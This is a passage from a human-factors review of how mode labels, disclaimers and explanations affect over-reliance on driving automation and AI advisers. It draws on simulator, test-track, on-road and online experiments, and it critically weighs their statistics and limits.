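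The comparison between the interfaces is weaker. With 12 students and ten events, each interface produced at most 120 events, so the gap of six percentage points is about seven events if the rates are per event. One or two easily confused students could account for much of it. The level-centred interface used names based on the SAE levels, such as "Partial-Auto", while the function-centred one used names of functions, such as "ACC" for adaptive cruise control. The better result may be due to these names, the separate controls or both, but it is consistent with Carsten and Martens's objection to SAE levels as labels.

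The experiment also shows a limit of formal models. Eom and colleagues had checked both designs beforehand and found no mode change in which the machine and the interface were incompatible. They had expected the level-centred interface to cause less confusion because it was more systematic. The students were still confused with both interfaces, and more often with the level-centred one.

### Meaningful names and reminders of the driver's role

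Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested labels that stated the duty as well as the mode. They work at BASt, the German federal institute for road research, and recruited 37 of its employees from outside automotive engineering. Participants watched short videos of the displays for seven systems, from adaptive cruise control to remote driving, and answered questions about each.

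One group of 18 people saw names in the style of car marketing. A Level 2 hands-off system was called "Pilot Cruise" and a Level 3 system "Ultimate Pilot". The other group, of 19, saw the same systems under the names "Assisted Mode hands-off" and "Automated Mode". For most systems, this group also saw a brief reminder after activation. The Level 2 reminder was "Please supervise and correct". Both groups saw the same icons and colours.

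| Question | Meaningful names and reminders | Marketing-style names |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% correct | 50% correct |
| Who performs the driving task? | 68% correct | 53% correct |
| How may you behave? | 68% correct | 51% correct |
| Which of six activities may you do? | 53% correct | 44% correct |
| Put the system names in order of automation | 6 of 19 people correct | 0 of 18 people correct |
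| Put the icons in order of automation | 15 of 19 people correct | 8 of 18 people correct |

The improvement of 23 percentage points on the driver's role is large, but the sample was small. The published test statistic implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 points. The advantage seemed greatest for the Level 2 hands-off system, where a driver is most likely to think that the car needs no supervision.

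The question about activities is the closest to over-reliance because it asked whether a driver could, for example, take a nap or watch a film. The difference between the groups on this question could have arisen by chance, so understanding one's role in general terms may not be enough to decide whether a particular activity is safe. Czupi and Shi cite an earlier comparison of displays by Tinga and colleagues. A display that showed what the driver had to do or was allowed to do gave people a clearer idea of the permitted activities, but they found a display of the automation's reliability more understandable and usable overall.

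Even with the better labels, 27% of the answers about the driver's role were wrong. All participants had read an explanation of the driving modes and the human role in each just before the test, and they had nothing else to attend to. A driver who has just picked up a rental car would probably do worse.

The names and the reminders changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. More than half of the people who saw the reminders reported using them to answer the questions, which suggests that a good name alone would have achieved less. A third group with meaningful names and no reminders would have settled this, and would also have tested the premise that a label that states the duty works better than one that gives only the mode's name.

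Changing the design does not always improve understanding. *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs* (2022) tested how well people understood several manufacturers' Level 2 displays. It found no significant difference between the designs, but people with more experience of Level 2 cars understood the displays better. Experience may have improved their understanding, or people who already understand such systems may be more inclined to use them. If experience is the reason, new owners and people who borrow a car face the greatest risk.

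### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did not react

The strongest evidence that noticing and instruction are not enough comes from three test-track experiments that researchers at Volvo Cars published in 2018. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on developing automated driving. Their car steered itself and followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. The participant's car reached the obstacle about three seconds later. Participants could also have glimpsed it from a curve 14 seconds before reaching it.

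In the first experiment, 30 drivers learned only that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip and that they should still supervise it. They got no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 16 drivers a two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility, and added a dashboard display designed for supervised automation, with a reminder for drivers who looked away too much. Drivers now paid more attention. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and the typical share of glances away that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. This time the car did not brake for the obstacle, and five drivers hit it, although all five had their eyes on the road throughout the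 last five seconds.

In the third experiment, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days earlier. The training covered specific limits, including obstacles that the car would not detect, and what to do about them. All the drivers got reminders to watch the road, and half also got reminders to hold the wheel.

| Instruction and reminders | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
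| Manual; reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| **Total** | **76** | **21 (28%)** |

The differences between the groups are small and could be due to chance. Keeping their hands on the wheel did not noticeably help drivers, and seven of the nine who crashed in the last group were holding the wheel shortly before they hit the obstacle. Holding down a pedal helps typists because they can tell from it which mode they are in, but drivers can't tell from holding a steering wheel whether the car is going to brake.

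Many of these drivers were wrong about what the car would do in its current mode, but none had missed a mode change, since the car stayed in the same mode. Of the 16 who crashed after the training, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. The drivers who crashed in the last two experiments rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. However, they gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may report high trust to explain why they did nothing.

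Drivers apparently gave more weight to half an hour of smooth driving than to the instructions. Even a visible fault did not reliably correct this. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

The experiments show that some drivers who have the relevant facts, and are looking in the right direction, still wait for the car to act. They do not show that instructions and reminders are useless, because every driver whose car failed to brake had received both, and there was no group without them to compare. Perhaps half of the drivers would have crashed without any instruction. Nor did anyone approach the obstacle while driving manually, so some of the 21 crashes may reflect a hard test with three seconds' warning. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions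 could be between about 19% and 39%.

### Replacing invented values with measured ones

The earlier formula for the share of over-reliance cases that a label prevents was n × c × (a + u × b), where n stands for noticing the label, u for understanding the duty it states and c for acting on the corrected belief. Experiments now give rough values for n and u. Pilots noticed 60 to 70% of mode changes, so n is about 0.65. In the experiment by Czupi and Shi, better labels raised correct answers about the driver's role from 50% to 73%. They therefore corrected about

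(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

of the wrong answers, which gives a value for u. With the earlier invented shares of people who are wrong about the mode (a = 0.2) or only about their duty (b = 0.3), the label prevents

0.65 × c × (0.2 + 0.46 × 0.3) = 0.22 × c

of the cases. Even if everyone acted on a corrected belief, such a label would prevent only about 22% of them.

If a vibration raised the chance of noticing to 0.95, the ceiling would rise from 22% to 32%. Perfect wording without the vibration would raise it about as much, to 33%. A designer who has made a label hard to overlook should therefore work next on what it tells people to do.

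These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine airline pilots with office employees and still depend on invented shares. The value of c is unknown. It cannot be estimated from the 72% of Volvo drivers who avoided the obstacle, because the researchers did not ask the drivers what they expected of the car just before the obstacle appeared. Many who avoided it may never have held a false belief, and many who hit it evidently still held one. To measure c, an experimenter would have to find drivers with a false belief, correct it with a label and see whether they act.

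### From simulators to roads and plants

Of the three effects, understanding has the clearest measured gain from a better label, 23 percentage points on questions about the driver's role. Signals that people can feel or hear improve noticing, though the gain varies with the signal and the task. Acting has improved in narrow ways. Typists made a third fewer mode errors with Monk's sounds, and NASA's trained pilots flew better with the reworded display. None of these experiments measured whether a mode label reduces crashes or overflows caused by over-reliance.

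Nearly all of the evidence comes from artificial settings, which bias it in both directions. People in experiments are probably more alert to modes than they would be in ordinary life. The students in the driving simulator faced ten events in 40 minutes, and after the first one or two they knew that someone would ask about the mode. Real drivers may go for weeks without a mode change that matters. A new label also attracts more attention than a familiar one, and Sellen and colleagues recognised that people might get used even to a pedal.

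On the other hand, people risk nothing in a simulator. On the Volvo test track, two test leaders rode in the car, one as a backup driver, and some participants said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Some of them might have braked for a real car on a real road.

Comparisons between two displays should carry over better than absolute rates, because both groups faced the same artificial conditions. It is reasonable to expect that "Assisted Mode hands-off" will mislead fewer drivers than "Pilot Cruise", but not that exactly 73% of their beliefs about their role will be right. A comparison can still fail to carry over if one display's advantage lasts only while it is new. Researchers could check this by repeating the test after some months of use, but Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only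 one long-term study under everyday conditions among their 103 papers. It followed Tesla drivers for six months. *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) cites on-road studies in which drivers were not sufficiently aware of which functions were active, even though the car displayed the mode.

None of these experiments tested plant operators, so applying the results to process control requires a further inference. Like pilots, operators are trained and know their equipment, so a short label may be enough for them to understand the mode. But they will probably find the label harder to notice. A pilot's mode label sits at the top of the main flight display, while an operator may supervise hundreds of control loops, each with its own small label, and most are off the screen at any moment. Operators may also take longer to discover a mode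 error, because the operator of a slow process may not touch the loop again that day, whereas a typist in the wrong mode finds out at the next keystroke.

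## Experiments on systems that only advise

Two ways to reduce over-reliance are to limit a system to advice and to label it as advisory. A system can have one without the other. For example, software may be unable to move a valve even though its display doesn't mention this, or it may act by itself even though its display reads ADVISE. Experiments can test the limit by changing what the system can do, or test the label by changing only what people read about it.

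In experiments on advice, over-reliance means following wrong advice. But a person who ignores all advice never follows wrong advice, so researchers also need to know how often people follow right advice. The difference between the two rates measures discernment. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has a discernment of 50 percentage points. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has none, because they follow right and wrong advice about equally often.

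### Limiting what the system does

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing versions of an automated system that did different amounts of the work. The work had four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the invented tank example, software could display the level, predict an overflow, recommend a lower inflow, or lower the inflow itself. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

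For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, and then averaged the results. Tau is 1 if every increase in automation came with a higher score and −1 if every increase came with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
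| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed, which supports limiting what a system does. But tau reflects only the order of the results, so these figures don't show how much performance fell.

The breakdowns in the second row were also complete, so participants had to do the whole task by hand. Wrong advice is a different kind of failure because the system still seems to be working. The −0.34 therefore reflects how well people took over, and is weak evidence of whether they would have caught a bad recommendation.

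Six of the experiments compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose an action. In these, the average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and can take over more easily.

A system crosses this line as soon as it recommends an action, even though an advisory label permits recommendations. The tank's AI adviser crosses it in ADVISE mode when it recommends reducing the inflow by 8 m³ per hour. It would stay on the safer side if it only predicted that the tank would overflow at 17:00. If the finding is right, "only advises" is too loose a limit, and some systems should inform people without recommending anything.

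However, judging by the published values, the −0.90 is based on only the two of the six experiments that measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1.00, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both experiments.

One of the two studies, from 2012, used a simulated process plant. Participants kept the plant's values within limits, and three aids gave them different amounts of help with faults, from diagnosing a fault to carrying out the repair. Participants had trouble returning to manual control only after using the most automated aid. But whichever aid they had, they tended to accept its diagnosis without checking it fully. Limiting the aid's automation seems to have protected their ability to take over without making them more critical of its diagnoses.

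In a follow-up experiment in the same study, people followed a wrong diagnosis in three ways. Some did not check all the relevant readings, some discounted readings that contradicted the diagnosis, and some looked at those readings without taking them in. A mode label addresses none of these errors, because people can make each of them while knowing that the aid is only offering a diagnosis.

The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's criteria for selecting studies reasonable, but they doubt that data from such studies can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Their doubt seems fair for process control, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students. An experienced plant operator might lose less skill by using an aid, or might have stopped checking it long ago.

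### Telling people to check the advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an early test of a label on advice, with 400 people recruited online. They answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong half the time.

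A control group saw plain advice, and three other groups each saw it with one change. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had been uncertain about. The last group got an argument or calculation that led to an answer without stating it.

The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

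| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often. Leaving out the answer and highlighting had the largest effect, but people in those two groups also followed right advice less often, though that decrease could have been due to chance. Only the disclaimer group followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often. The disclaimer was also the only change that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance. This measure, the ratio of the two rates, rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

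The disclaimer helped less with the estimates. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, 61% of people followed harmful advice without the disclaimer and 53% with it. The disclaimer also reduced how often people followed helpful advice, from 80% to 74%, so their ability to tell helpful advice from harmful advice hardly changed.

The improvement on the logic questions is promising but could be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise about 4% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing. But the study made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number. Even if there were no real effects, one or two would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop in following wrong advice, from 56% to 44%, was right at that threshold.

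Participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, but Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, or varying it within the conversation.

This experiment tested only part of an advisory label. Participants had to enter the final answer themselves, so they all knew that the language model was giving advice, and there was no mode confusion for the disclaimer to correct. The disclaimer reminded them of their duty, the fourth item in a full label.

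### A boat that acted while it explained itself

People can be less sure who is acting when a system both controls a process and describes what should happen. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a five-metre experimental ferry in a harbour that operators supervised from shore. After an alert about an unusual hazard, an AI model used a camera image to choose a short path from a set of options. The boat followed that path at one knot until the operator took over with a joystick.

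Five people took part, three of whom had never driven a boat. The hazard was a flag on a buoy warning of divers. In one run, the operator's screen showed the action "Proceed mid-channel left of buoy, slow speed, maintain lookout for divers." The boat was performing this manoeuvre by itself, but an operator could read the text as a recommendation to carry out. The operator of the invented tank made the opposite mistake and read a recommendation as a report of something already done. In both cases, a few words about who was acting would remove the ambiguity.

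The joystick makes the question of control more complicated. When an operator pushes it, the software blends the two sets of commands according to

command = (1 − α) × autonomy + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator,

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the takeover. At first, the boat's own commands still have their full weight and the operator's have half. When α reaches 1, only the operator's commands count. In between, both are steering, so a label that could show only AUTO or MANUAL would be wrong for part of every takeover.

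Christensen and colleagues concluded that operators under time pressure need an explicit display, always visible, of the mode and who has control. They recommend a banner at every change. Participants also found the AI's text too long to read when they had to act, and those who focused on the camera view often missed information on the map. A label for this boat would therefore have to be short and placed where the operator is already looking.

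All five participants took control safely and reached the dock. They all used the same interface, so the trial can show what operators found difficult but not whether a better label would help. The researchers describe the trial as formative, and it is mainly useful here for identifying what a later experiment should test.

### More agreement without more discernment

Designers often add explanations to advice, hoping that people will judge it better. In two experiments from 2026, participants made more correct decisions when they saw more information, but largely because they agreed with the AI more often.

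In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 advertisements with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. A second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a third saw an explanation of the overall advice, and a fourth saw all of these and an explanation for each verdict.

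| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Everything | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose by about five points between these groups, with the other two groups in the middle, at 63.1% and 63.9%. But discernment barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8.

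Agreement alone can produce such a gain. If people follow a share x of right advice and a share y of wrong advice, their rate of correct decisions is

0.75x + 0.25(1 − y).

Suppose they follow both correct and incorrect advice ten percentage points more often. Their accuracy rises by 7.5 points from the cases where the AI is right and falls by 2.5 points from those where it is wrong, a net gain of five points with no change in discernment. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would not improve their accuracy.

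The increase in following wrong advice was less certain than the increase in following right advice. Rates of following wrong advice did not differ detectably across the four groups. However, when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups by whether they saw separate verdicts, people followed wrong advice 64.2% of the time with the verdicts and 58.1% without, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

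The separate verdicts seem to have persuaded people when they matched. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Even so, showing the verdicts raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 62.5% to 75% when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. Both verdicts came from the same AI model, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent appraisers would be.

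A similar pattern appeared among 57 people who checked alerts about cyberattacks on drones. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave each person 20 alerts. The detection software had classified 14 of them correctly and six wrongly. One group saw only the software's classification. Another could also explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

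| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the software** | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| **Kept a correct first judgment when the software was wrong** | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| **Correct decisions** | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The middle row is the most worrying, because people who had judged an alert correctly by themselves usually gave up that judgment after using the chatbot. People with the chatbot still made more correct decisions overall than people who saw only the verdict, because the software was usually right. A person who agreed with every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, about as often as the people with the chatbot.

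Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may make advice easier to accept without checking. This is plausible, but fluency can't be the whole explanation because the dashboard reduced self-reliance too. The sample was small, and the published test statistic for the middle row seems too large for 57 people whose scores varied so widely. The general direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact difference between the chatbot and the dashboard.

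The two experiments show that a designer could add information to advice, see people make more correct decisions, and wrongly conclude that they had become better at catching errors. Neither experiment varied an advisory label.

### Over-reliance when the mode is clear

Participants in these advice experiments made the final decisions themselves. The car buyers did not expect the AI to set a price, and the people checking drone alerts knew that they had to approve or reject each verdict. Participants followed wrong advice even though they were not confused about the mode.

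The same thing can happen in a control room. Suppose the tank's level is steady and the AI adviser is in ADVISE mode. The adviser recommends raising the inflow to 42 m³ per hour to make up for lost production, but its calculation leaves out the outlet valve's limit of 36 m³ per hour. The operator reads the label, understands that the adviser will not act, and raises the inflow by hand, and three hours later the tank overflows.

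This operator knew the mode and who had to make the change, but relied on software whose judgment was not good enough. The label suggested earlier, "ADVISE: you must make this change", could make this accident more likely. It corrects the belief that the adviser has already acted, but it also presents the recommendation as an order. The label "ADVISE: no change made. Check the outlet limit before deciding" would address both problems, if the designer knows which limit needs checking.

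Following advice without checking it can also be reasonable. In the used-car experiment, accepting every recommendation would have made 75% of decisions correct, more than any group achieved. Checking takes time, and people who cannot tell good advice from bad may gain nothing by it. But accepting all advice is a poor policy in a plant if a rare piece of wrong advice can cause a disaster, because the harm from the worst decisions then matters more than the average number of correct ones.

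Limiting a system to advice leaves time for someone to object before anything happens, but whether anyone does depends on what they can check. An operator who can see the outlet valve's capacity beside the recommendation might catch the error. If the operator sees only a persuasive explanation, they may be more likely to accept the recommendation.

### An experiment that varies only the label

An experiment to isolate the effect of an advisory label would give every participant the same adviser, with the same authority and the same recommendations at the same times, and vary only the words beside each recommendation. The adviser would need at least two modes, because a label can't correct mode confusion if there is only one mode.

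The tank would work well as a simulation. The adviser would start in ALONE mode and sometimes drop to ADVISE without a sound. Researchers would assign participants at random to one of four labels, all of the same size and colour:

| Words beside the recommendation | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| TANK 1 | The baseline, with something to look at but no information about the mode |
| ADVISE | Whether the name of the mode is enough |
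| ADVISE: no change made | Whether stating who acts helps further |
| ADVISE: no change made. Check before deciding | Whether a reminder to judge the advice helps further |

Each participant would face two kinds of test. In one, the adviser drops to ADVISE and gives correct advice, and the participant over-relies by doing nothing, thinking the adviser has acted. In the other, the participant already knows the adviser is in ADVISE, but its recommendation is wrong, and the participant over-relies by carrying it out. A label that names the mode should reduce errors in the first kind of test, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce them in the second.

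In some tests, the researchers would pause the simulation, cover the screen and ask the participant who was going to change the inflow. They could then uncover the label, ask again, and see what the participant did. This would measure c, the chance that a corrected belief leads to action. The pauses should be rare, because people who expect the question will start watching the label.

The second kind of test would also have to include plenty of correct advice. A label that made people reject right and wrong recommendations equally often would reduce over-reliance without helping them tell the two apart.

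Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 56% to 44% in following wrong advice, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.56 × 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.12² ≈ 268

independent responses to wrong advice for each label. Bo and colleagues had at most about 100 per group on the logic questions. Several responses from one person are not fully independent, so a study with repeated tests would need more responses in total, though fewer people. It should also bring participants back after some weeks of regular use, to see whether the effect lasts.

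## How drivers use and understand labelled modes on the road

Mode labels may work less well on a public road than in a laboratory, because drivers have to deal with traffic and nobody stops the drive to ask them which mode is on. In September 2022, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people driving a car with several automation modes on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden.

### Errors in 12 hours of driving

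All the drivers commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control, and none worked in the car industry. Each drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h, in manual mode, Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the driver had to hold the wheel and watch the road. A second driver, hidden in the back seat, simulated Level 3 by driving the car. The car offered Level 3 for about 8 minutes in each direction, and the driver accepted by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel.

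The researchers explained both automated modes beforehand. Drivers used one dashboard display on the way out and another on the way back, in varied order. They said what they were thinking as they drove.

| What the driver did | Times with display A | Times with display B | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 16 | 3 | Probably 4 |
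| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The 51 errors amount to about one every 14 minutes. The number of drivers in the second row is uncertain because Kim and colleagues give four in their text and 15 in their table. Four seems right, since the text describes drivers who tried repeatedly, and Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson found in *Mind Over Matter* (2025) that only five drivers made any error of this general kind on the same trips.

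Keeping both hands on the wheel at Level 3 is harmless, but letting go at Level 2 is closer to over-reliance. In nine of the 11 cases, drivers let go completely. In the other two, their hands hovered near the wheel, as if they were testing the car.

The confusion after takeover requests could be more dangerous. When Level 3 ended, the car went to manual, but two of the three confused drivers had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. A driver who expects this might wait for the car to steer when nobody is steering. All three were confused only at their first takeover request, so they seem to have learned quickly. In an online survey that Kim and others published in 2024, drivers preferred the car to go to manual after such a request. Since expectations differ, the display has to show clearly which mode follows.

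Drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident eventually noticed from the display that it was off, but the display did not show the reason. They did not understand why it had switched off, and they made the same mistake again. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Kim and colleagues suggest that the display should explain the reason for the change when a driver repeats an error.

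### Drivers of real Teslas

The Level 3 mode in Gothenburg was a simulation, but drivers of cars on sale make similar errors. Van der Ploeg and colleagues review three studies of the Tesla Model S. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley recorded her own experiences with the car for six months and found that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever. Several times she made the car speed up when she meant to change lanes.

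In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers believed the car was at Level 2 when it was only controlling its speed, or when they were driving manually. They usually discovered the mistake from the car's behaviour or from the researchers, and seldom from the display. One driver noticed that he was having to steer, and only then saw that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing from the dashboard. According to Kim and colleagues, drivers in that study also missed an accidental switch-off, although the car signalled it with a sound and a visual change.

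None of the mode confusion in the three Tesla studies led to a hazard. The studies show that drivers can overlook a mode display on the road even when they are alert, but not how often this leads to a hazard.

### Errors under a clearer display

Novakazi and colleagues reanalysed the Gothenburg drives to find out why the errors happened. Display A had caused misunderstandings in an earlier study. Display B was a redesign with clearer cues about what the car could do and what the driver had to do. If poor design had caused most of the errors, display B should have reduced them.

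The clearer display did not reduce mode confusion. Novakazi and colleagues classified the errors differently from Kim and colleagues and counted 64, 31 with display A and 33 with display B. They found 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the 16 drivers, ten cases with the older display and 15 with the clearer one.

They then assigned each error to one main source, using video, the drivers' comments and interviews after the drive:

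| Main source of the error | Missed a required action | Took a wrong action | Mode confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding what the system is for | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Experience with other systems | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Expectations, often from the media | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Trust in the car in that situation | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **37** | **25** |

One driver had read that Level 3 worked in the city and so wanted to use it there. Another thought it would work "anywhere, everywhere", although the briefing had restricted it to certain highways. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that preconceptions caused much of the misuse and that better displays alone cannot prevent it. They recommend public education, clearer communication about what these systems can do, and more standardised systems.

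The drivers' comments support the idea that preconceptions matter, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. All four sources are the driver's beliefs or attitudes, with no category for an unclear display or a poor briefing, so the researchers could not have attributed an error mainly to either. The sources also overlap, as Novakazi and colleagues acknowledge. The main source of mode confusion nearly restates the problem, because it mostly means that drivers did not understand the difference between Level 2 and Level 3.

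The comparison of the displays also has limits. Errors that persisted with both displays might be less common with a third. During Level 2 driving, neither display showed whether Level 3 was available, which may have encouraged drivers to keep trying the buttons. At Level 2, display A showed a large picture of hands on the wheel, while display B used a small icon. Kim and colleagues think this may explain why drivers let go of the wheel more often with display B, which would mean that display B was less clear about the driver's most important duty.

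But the difference was only seven cases against four, among five drivers, and could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the much larger difference in attempts to switch on Level 3, 16 against three, to trial and error rather than to the display. One or two persistent drivers could have produced either difference.

### The TNO assessment of a BMW

Van der Ploeg and colleagues assessed a BMW 740d, a car already on sale, near Düsseldorf, Germany. The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering whether vehicle approval should cover how drivers and automation interact. It wanted to know whether assessors could use SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), a standard for finding dangers in systems working as designed.

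The car has several modes, including these three:

| BMW's name | SAE level | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted Driving Mode | 2 | Hold the wheel and watch the road |
| Assisted Driving Mode Plus | 2 | Watch the road, but may let go of the wheel |
| Personal Pilot | 3 | Take over when the car asks |

The assessors first used the owner's manual to draw a diagram of the modes and the changes between them. For each change they studied, they listed how communication could fail. For example, a driver might miss a symbol, see it without thinking about it, or misread it. They then looked for these failures on the road, concentrating on two mode changes.

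The first was the change from Assisted Driving Mode to the hands-free Plus mode. The assessors had understood from the manual that the car would make this change by itself. On the road, the dashboard showed that the Plus mode was "ready", but the car did not switch to it until the driver let go of the wheel. The car's message mentioned a comfortable hand position near the wheel but did not tell the driver to let go. This confusion seems fairly safe, because a driver who thinks the hands-free mode is already on will let go, which switches it on if it is still available.

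The second was the change from Personal Pilot to manual. Personal Pilot works only in motorway queues below 60 km/h. In one test, it had been on for a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator all the way down, but the car did not respond because he was touching the wheel too lightly for the sensors to detect. He thought he had taken over, but the car was still in control. Once he gripped the wheel firmly, he could drive off.

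The car complied with UN Regulation No 157, under which the accelerator ends a Level 3 mode only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The rule protects drivers who touch the pedal by accident, but here a driver pressed the pedal and it had no effect. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest a spoken or other audible warning to grip the wheel. Other drivers in the tests took over without trouble when they didn't need to accelerate or brake at once.

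The assessors also criticised the message "Personal Pilot ending soon", which appeared before some roadworks. It had no countdown, so a driver could not know whether "soon" meant five seconds or thirty. The driver in the test was watching the road and took over promptly, but someone reading a phone might not have.

The assessors also made two smaller findings about labels. The manual describes green lights on the steering wheel for the two assisted modes, but they never came on, even though the assessors had enabled them. The manual also doesn't make clear which mode follows Personal Pilot. When the assessors switched on Personal Pilot from Level 2, the car later went to manual driving, the same change that had surprised drivers in Gothenburg.

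A complete label would show what can end the current mode, but this is hardly possible for Personal Pilot, whose manual lists more than 30 conditions for its use, including a dry road, a mobile phone signal, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves. A more realistic label would show the time left and what the driver must do next.

The TNO report lists an abbreviation for a "Mode Confusion Questionnaire" but does not describe it or give any results from it. The assessment also had no sample of ordinary drivers, so it can identify weaknesses in the car's communication but cannot show how many owners they would confuse. Van der Ploeg and colleagues did not calculate the risk of harm from each weakness, and they doubt that their tests covered every situation that could cause confusion.

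They recommend the method as a supplement to existing approval rules. An assessor could give the manufacturer a list of possible failures and require proof that none of them occur. This would make the company that can change the design responsible for testing it. They also warn that assessors' experience can bias the results, since someone who has driven many automated cars may not be confused by a display that puzzles a new owner.

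### What hand positions can prove

Much of the evidence of mode confusion in Gothenburg was the position of drivers' hands. This evidence is open to Plum and Shi's objection that behaviour alone does not show what a driver believes. Plum and Shi know of no standard test of mode awareness in driving. They also argue that mode awareness is a matter of degree, since a driver may be right about some features of a mode and wrong about others.

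The objection applies to Novakazi and colleagues' count of 25 cases of mode confusion. Kim and colleagues' table shows a total of 26 cases of hands off at Level 2, hands on at Level 3 and uncertainty after a takeover request, and 23 of these concern hand position. The two counts probably cover nearly the same events.

A driver who lets go of the wheel at Level 2 may have mistaken the mode for Level 3. Kim and colleagues also consider that drivers may have misunderstood the briefing, wanted to test the car, or carried over a habit from Level 3 even though they knew the mode had changed. A label could correct confusion about the mode or a misunderstanding of the briefing, but it could not stop drivers from testing the car or acting out of habit.

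Eleven of the 16 drivers never let go of the wheel at Level 2, but this does not prove that all 11 knew which mode was on, because a driver who holds the wheel in every mode out of habit would do the same.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 drivers are at Level 2 and 20 of them think that it is Level 3. Of these 20, 16 let go of the wheel. If 10% of the other 80 also let go, for reasons of their own, the share of hands-off drivers who are confused is

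16 / (16 + 8) = 67%.

If 30% of the other drivers let go, the share falls to

16 / (16 + 24) = 40%.

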